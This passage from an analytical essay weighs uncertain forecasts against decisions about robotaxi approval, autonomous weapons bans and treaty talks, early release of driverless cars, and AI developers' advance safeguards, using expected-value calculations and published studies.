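Outsiders can't do most of these calculations for companies other than Waymo. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Federal rules require all of these companies to report crashes, but not mileage.

A crash count means very little without the mileage. The institute found ten police-reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024 involving Zoox vehicles, some of which may have had a human supervisor on board. That is about two and a half times the human crash rate if the vehicles drove one million miles, but about a quarter of it if they drove ten million. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and city, and to separate miles driven with a human supervisor from miles driven without one.

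That separation would matter a great deal for Tesla. Its paid rides in Austin still had an employee on board at the start of 2026, and miles driven that way show how safe the car and the employee are together. The drivers' logs behind METR's estimate of Tesla's progress don't show how safe the car is alone either, since they come from privately owned cars with a person ready to take over. Waymo's 271 million miles are no evidence of whether Tesla's robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

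## Which decisions a forecast can justify

A city may have to decide whether to allow a robotaxi operator that doesn't publish its mileage. Even with complete figures, the city would have to guess how well next year's cars will drive. How good that guess must be depends on the decision the city will base on it.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a harm of 20. If p is the chance that the harm would otherwise happen, the precaution pays when 20p is more than 1, which means when p is above 5%. Now suppose that releasing a system gains 1 if it is safe and loses 20 if it is unsafe, and that p is the chance that it is unsafe. The expected result of release is

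(1 − p) − 20p,

which is positive only when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

| Chance of danger | Expected result of the precaution | Expected result of release |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 5% | 0 | −0.05 |
| 10% | +1 | −1.1 |
| 30% | +5 | −5.3 |
| 60% | +11 | −11.6 |

One forecaster may put the danger at 10% and another at 60%, but on these figures both should take the precaution and refuse the release now.

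The calculation leaves out several considerations. A precaution that works only half the time is justified only if the chance of danger is above 10%. There are also usually other options besides releasing today and never releasing. At a 4% chance of danger, immediate release has an expected gain of 0.16, but a test that reliably catches an unsafe system would raise that to 0.86, even after subtracting 0.1 for the test itself. Gains and losses may fall on different people, as when a company collects the fares and a pedestrian is injured. Refusing to release a system also has a downside if the existing alternative is dangerous. Some people also think certain acts are wrong whatever the expected gain, an objection that matters most for weapons.

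### Machines compared with soldiers

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Arkin (2015), a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the best-known case for developing such weapons. He starts from how badly people behave in war. Soldiers have killed civilians for millennia, and he doubts that anyone can reform them. A machine therefore wouldn't have to behave very well to do better than they do.

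He expects future machines to clear it for several reasons. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no anger or frustration. It may have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources before it shoots. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the human habit of fitting new information to an expected story, which contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers might also report their crimes.

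Arkin uses this forecast to argue for continuing the research and against banning the weapons in advance, because better weapons might save lives. But he supports a moratorium on development and deployment until people can agree on definitions and find out whether the benefits are real. He doesn't explain how research would continue under a moratorium on development. Even after the moratorium, he would use the weapons only for narrow missions, such as clearing a room or guarding a perimeter, in wars between states and alongside human troops.

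Critics object to using soldiers as the standard. They argue that an army that deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. This is a good argument against deploying a weapon knowing that it will target civilians. It is less persuasive about accidental deaths, because the law of war accepts some of those from human attacks too.

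*Making the Case* (2016), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to argue for a ban, questions the point about emotion. Fear and anger lead soldiers to kill civilians, but compassion and a strong reluctance to kill hold them back. A ruler who orders troops to fire on their own people has to worry that they will refuse, but would not have that worry with machines. Nobody has measured the net effect, which probably differs between a disciplined army and a brutal one.

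### Who may lawfully be attacked

Arkin's forecast depends heavily on machines learning to tell whom they may attack, which is much harder than learning to recognise a rifle. Better sensing can enable a weapon to distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. But in many places men carry guns as a matter of honour, and peacekeepers and neutral troops carry them too. Suppose 1,000 people in a district carry rifles, of whom 550 are active fighters, 400 are herders, guards or police, and 50 are fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender. A weapon that recognised rifles perfectly and attacked whoever held one would have the wrong target 45% of the time.

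Soldiers in uniform also stop being lawful targets once they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A badly wounded soldier lying in a ditch may look the same to a sensor as a soldier lying in ambush, and a warship whose guns no longer work may have the same radar profile as one that can still fire. People can often tell these apart from context and from how they expect others to behave.

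Even an attack on an active fighter is unlawful if a reasonable commander would judge the expected civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage. A machine might count the people near a tank, but the value of destroying the tank depends on the rest of the battle, what other means are available, and whether there will be another chance. As with driverless cars, progress on sensing doesn't by itself make the whole system safe.

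Telling military targets from civilians is easier in some places. Submarines rarely carry civilians, and tanks, artillery and combat aircraft have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. In a marked-off area of sea or desert, a machine might identify military equipment as well as a person could, though it would still have trouble recognising surrender. Human Rights Watch replies that armies don't limit weapons to the uses that justified them. Defenders of cluster bombs once described strikes on lone targets in empty deserts, but armies used the bombs in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. That history is a reason to doubt promises to use autonomous weapons only in such areas, though it doesn't show that an anti-submarine weapon would be used in a city.

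Designers could also have the weapon refer decisions to a person whenever it is uncertain. This defeats much of the military purpose of autonomy, which is to fight faster than people can react and to keep working when the enemy jams the radio. It also works only if the weapon can detect its own uncertainty. Judging an attack is harder than judging a refund, and even the newest AI agents in Rabanser and colleagues' tests were not always better than older ones at telling their own successes from their failures.

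### Objections that better technology would not answer

Some objections to autonomous weapons rest on forecasts about what machines will be unable to do, and progress could prove those forecasts wrong. Other objections would apply even if the machines worked perfectly.

| Objection | Would better technology answer it? |
|---|---|
| The weapon confuses civilian and military objects | Yes, and soonest at sea, in the air and against tanks |
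| It fails to recognise a wounded or surrendering fighter | Possibly, but it would have to understand context |
| It can't weigh civilian deaths against military advantage | Only if machines come close to human judgement |
| Nobody is answerable for an unlawful killing | Partly, if weapons become predictable, but the rest needs new law |
| A machine should not decide who dies | No |
| Cheap weapons allow a few people to kill very many | No, it makes the problem worse |

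Human Rights Watch argues that a machine can't commit a crime because it has no intentions, and that a commander who couldn't foresee the machine's attack may not be guilty of one either. American law also protects weapon makers who follow the government's specifications. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that courts can already punish people who launch them with criminal intent or criminal negligence, but that doesn't cover a careful launch that goes wrong. Engineers can't close this gap alone, but a legislature could by making commanders answer for whatever they launch.

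One philosophical version of the dignity objection draws on Thomas Nagel's argument that people owe each other respect as persons even while they fight. On this view, if a machine selects the target, nobody has considered whether that person should die. The obvious reply is that the officer who launches the weapon does the killing, just like an officer who fires a cruise missile at a map reference without knowing who is there. A revised argument accepts this and compares using autonomous weapons to mutilating a corpse. Mutilation doesn't hurt the dead, but it is wrong because people share an understanding that it expresses contempt, and many people see killing by machine in the same way. In a 2015 survey cited by Human Rights Watch, 56% of about 1,000 people from 54 countries opposed these weapons. The revised argument doesn't depend on how accurate the weapons are, but it would weaken if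 people got used to them.

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that both sides have paid too much attention to accuracy. A weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, because the army can send three. If their failures are independent, at least one of the three will work 99.2% of the time. But sending three also increases the risk to civilians. If each weapon has a 5% chance of hitting the wrong person, the chance that at least one does is 14%.

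Russell mainly fears the scale of attack that autonomous weapons would allow. He describes a drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and because none needs a pilot, one person could launch them all. The attacker could select victims by age, sex or ethnic group. Russell also notes that people who claim autonomous weapons protect civilians assume armies will use them much as they now use remotely piloted drones. If the new weapons killed half as many civilians per attack but their low cost led to five times as many attacks, civilian deaths would be two and a half times as high.

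Russell also recalls that some forecasts of the technology itself were badly wrong. Around 2015, Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners said that autonomous weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. In 2017, Russia's ambassador told him that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. A Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu attack drone earlier that year, and a UN report later described Kargus autonomously hunting retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Anyone planning a treaty around the 20-year estimate would have started far too late.

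### A ban in advance, and the treaty talks

Human Rights Watch's case for banning autonomous weapons before armies have them relies on the precautionary principle, which countries adopted for environmental harm in 1992. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. The organisation argues that the weapons would be hard to eliminate after large investments, that nobody knows whether technology will solve their problems, and that negotiating a treaty costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

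In terms of the opening calculation, Human Rights Watch underestimates the harm a ban could do. If Arkin is right, the main harm would be the deaths of civilians whom better weapons would have saved, and the burden of negotiations would be trivial by comparison. Human Rights Watch can answer part of this objection, since remotely controlled weapons with good sensors can be precise and keep soldiers out of danger while a person still decides when to fire. It also has the stronger argument about reversibility. Countries could amend a ban if the evidence for safer weapons became strong, but they would find it much harder to take the weapons away from armies and militias that had come to depend on them. The ban on blinding laser weapons is a precedent, since countries agreed to it before anyone had used the weapons widely.

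By 2026 the proposal had become less absolute. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, called for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. The ICRC would likewise prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Better technology could make a weapon predictable enough to avoid prohibition, but only if the weapon does not directly target people.

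Countries have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus, according to its chair's remarks at a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). The report contained elements for a possible agreement. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had welcomed the draft as reflecting areas where countries' views had converged. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

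Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked a November conference in Geneva, which had to decide the matter, to start those negotiations, but their request failed. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

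Early on 21 November the members settled for two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may now develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding treaty was still possible. It is, but the countries that opposed one will have the same veto in 2028. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as others did for landmines and cluster bombs. They would probably get stronger rules, but not the signatures of the countries that build the most advanced weapons. Russell's group discussed a narrower bargain, a ban on autonomous weapons below a certain size, modelled on an 1868 agreement against small exploding projectiles. It would cover the swarms of tiny drones he describes and let large powers keep their submarines and tanks, but it would also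 accept that machines may choose whom to kill.

Time to act in advance is running out. According to activists cited by the Los Angeles Times, drones that can choose and strike targets on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not in large numbers.

### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026, the American military insisted that AI companies allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that such weapons lacked proper oversight and safeguards. Anthropic repeated the reliability argument in a second statement the next day.

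Amodei wrote that the weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that the department hadn't accepted Anthropic's offer to help with research to make the systems more reliable. Anthropic was willing to prepare for a future capability but not to supply it early, which is the combination the opening calculation supports. This position lasts only while the models remain unreliable, and Amodei didn't say in the statement what test result would change it. Without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell how much improvement Anthropic would require of a military system or whether commercial pressure has lowered the standard.

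The statement also covers only general models such as Claude, and a drone that homes in on the shape of a tank doesn't need one. The government still responded to the refusal by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the company has since won one court challenge and lost another.

### Cars slightly safer than people

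For driverless cars, the strongest argument for early release is that people die while officials wait. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, pointed out that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more would die if the country waited for perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how Nidhi Kalra, who had earlier calculated the miles needed to prove a car safe, and David Groves set out to answer his question.

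*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and Groves, compared releasing autonomous vehicles when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios that varied how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that releasing them at 10% could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the long term, this policy did better than waiting under every combination of conditions they tested.

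Part of the reason is an assumption that cars improve through use. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* says that releasing them earlier lets them improve more quickly. Suppose, for example, that the cars do a fifth of American driving, in which human drivers would kill 7,000 people a year. If the cars are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 700 of those lives a year. Improving to 90% safer raises that to 6,300.

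| What happens over 20 years | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| Early release, and the cars go from 10% to 90% safer in 10 years because of use | 98,000 |
| Early release, and they take all 20 years | 70,000 |
| Early release, and they stay 10% safer | 14,000 |
| Release only at 90%, which takes 20 years | 0 |
| Release only at 90%, which takes 5 years because developers can't sell the cars until then | 94,500 |

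Early release wins easily even if use teaches the developers nothing, as long as the cars keep improving. It loses only if a strict rule would make developers improve the cars much faster than they would with cars already on sale. The last row is an extreme case, but it is plausible that a strict rule would give developers such an incentive. RAND's scenarios can't have included one that strong, because early release won in all of them.

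The policy also requires officials to know that the cars are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a fleet with that advantage would have to drive about 22 billion miles to prove it from deaths alone. In practice officials would have to rely on injury crashes and a safety case, and they might be wrong. But a small error would do only modest harm here. If the cars are either 10% safer or 10% more dangerous, a year of use would either prevent or cause 700 deaths, so release would save lives on average as long as the chance that the cars are more dangerous is below 50%. The equivalent threshold in the opening calculation was about 5%. The 50% threshold would fall sharply if one fault could cause crashes across the whole fleet before anyone stopped the cars.

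The total number of lives saved also doesn't show who dies. Of the 6,300 people killed in the first year of early release, perhaps 2,000 would have been safe with human drivers, while the cars would have saved 2,700 others. Those 2,000 never agreed to be put at risk for the others' benefit. A defender of early release can reply that nobody agrees to the risk from human drivers either, and that no one knows beforehand which group they will be in, so the change lowers everyone's risk. This reply works if the benefits are spread that widely, but not if a company tests its least reliable cars in one neighbourhood and sells the improved ones elsewhere.

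Public trust is a practical problem. Fronteras Desk's *Waiting For Perfect Self-Driving Cars Could Cost Lives* notes that people dislike giving up control and don't trust machines. If an early crash caused enough anger to delay the much safer cars by a year, 6,300 more people would die, as many as the slightly safer cars would save in nine years. Waiting doesn't remove this risk, since a car that is 90% safer will still kill people, but it lets the public weigh the first death against a better safety record. Waymo's cars have a far lower injury-crash rate than human drivers, so the case for using them on ordinary city streets no longer depends on a 10% margin.

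### Deciding the response beforehand

Under safety frameworks such as OpenAI's, AI developers need to forecast when a model will reach a dangerous capability so that they have safeguards ready. If a safeguard takes nine months to build and there is a 30% chance a model will need it sooner, a developer who doesn't start building until a test detects the capability has a 30% chance of having to either stop work or continue without the safeguard.

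The European Union has built such forecasts into its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply with EU law. Signatories define levels of risk in advance and estimate when they will develop a model that exceeds the highest level their models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. This is a sensible use of an uncertain forecast, because an error of a few months changes when work on safeguards starts and doesn't by itself put a dangerous model into use. But the developers make the estimates themselves, and a late date saves them money in the short run. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate progress on tests, so a developer that wants its safeguards ready on time should start well before its median date.

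A safeguard can also take effect before anyone has proved it necessary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protection against theft of the model and against its misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Tests hadn't shown that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but they no longer ruled out that possibility. Waiting for proof of danger would have delayed the protection, and requiring proof of safety before any release might have kept the model off the market.

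David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology cheaply early on but can't foresee which changes it will need. Once they can see the harm, change is slow and expensive because factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology. Human Rights Watch makes nearly the same point about weapons, warning that a technology is hard to stop after large investments.

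The dilemma isn't always a reason to act early. Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion if a government imposes it now and $10 billion if it waits until the technology is widespread, and that waiting will show whether the restriction is needed before serious harm occurs. The expected cost of waiting is $10 billion multiplied by the chance that the restriction will prove necessary, so waiting costs less on average if that chance is below 10%. If the harm would come before the evidence, the government has to add the cost of that harm to the cost of waiting, which lowers the threshold.

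Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and choosing decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. A city can do this by licensing a few driverless cars for a year on a dozen streets, and an AI company can do it by running a new model on its own computers, where it can switch the model off. These controls are not available once anyone can download a model's weights, or once many factories have learned to make a small autonomous drone.
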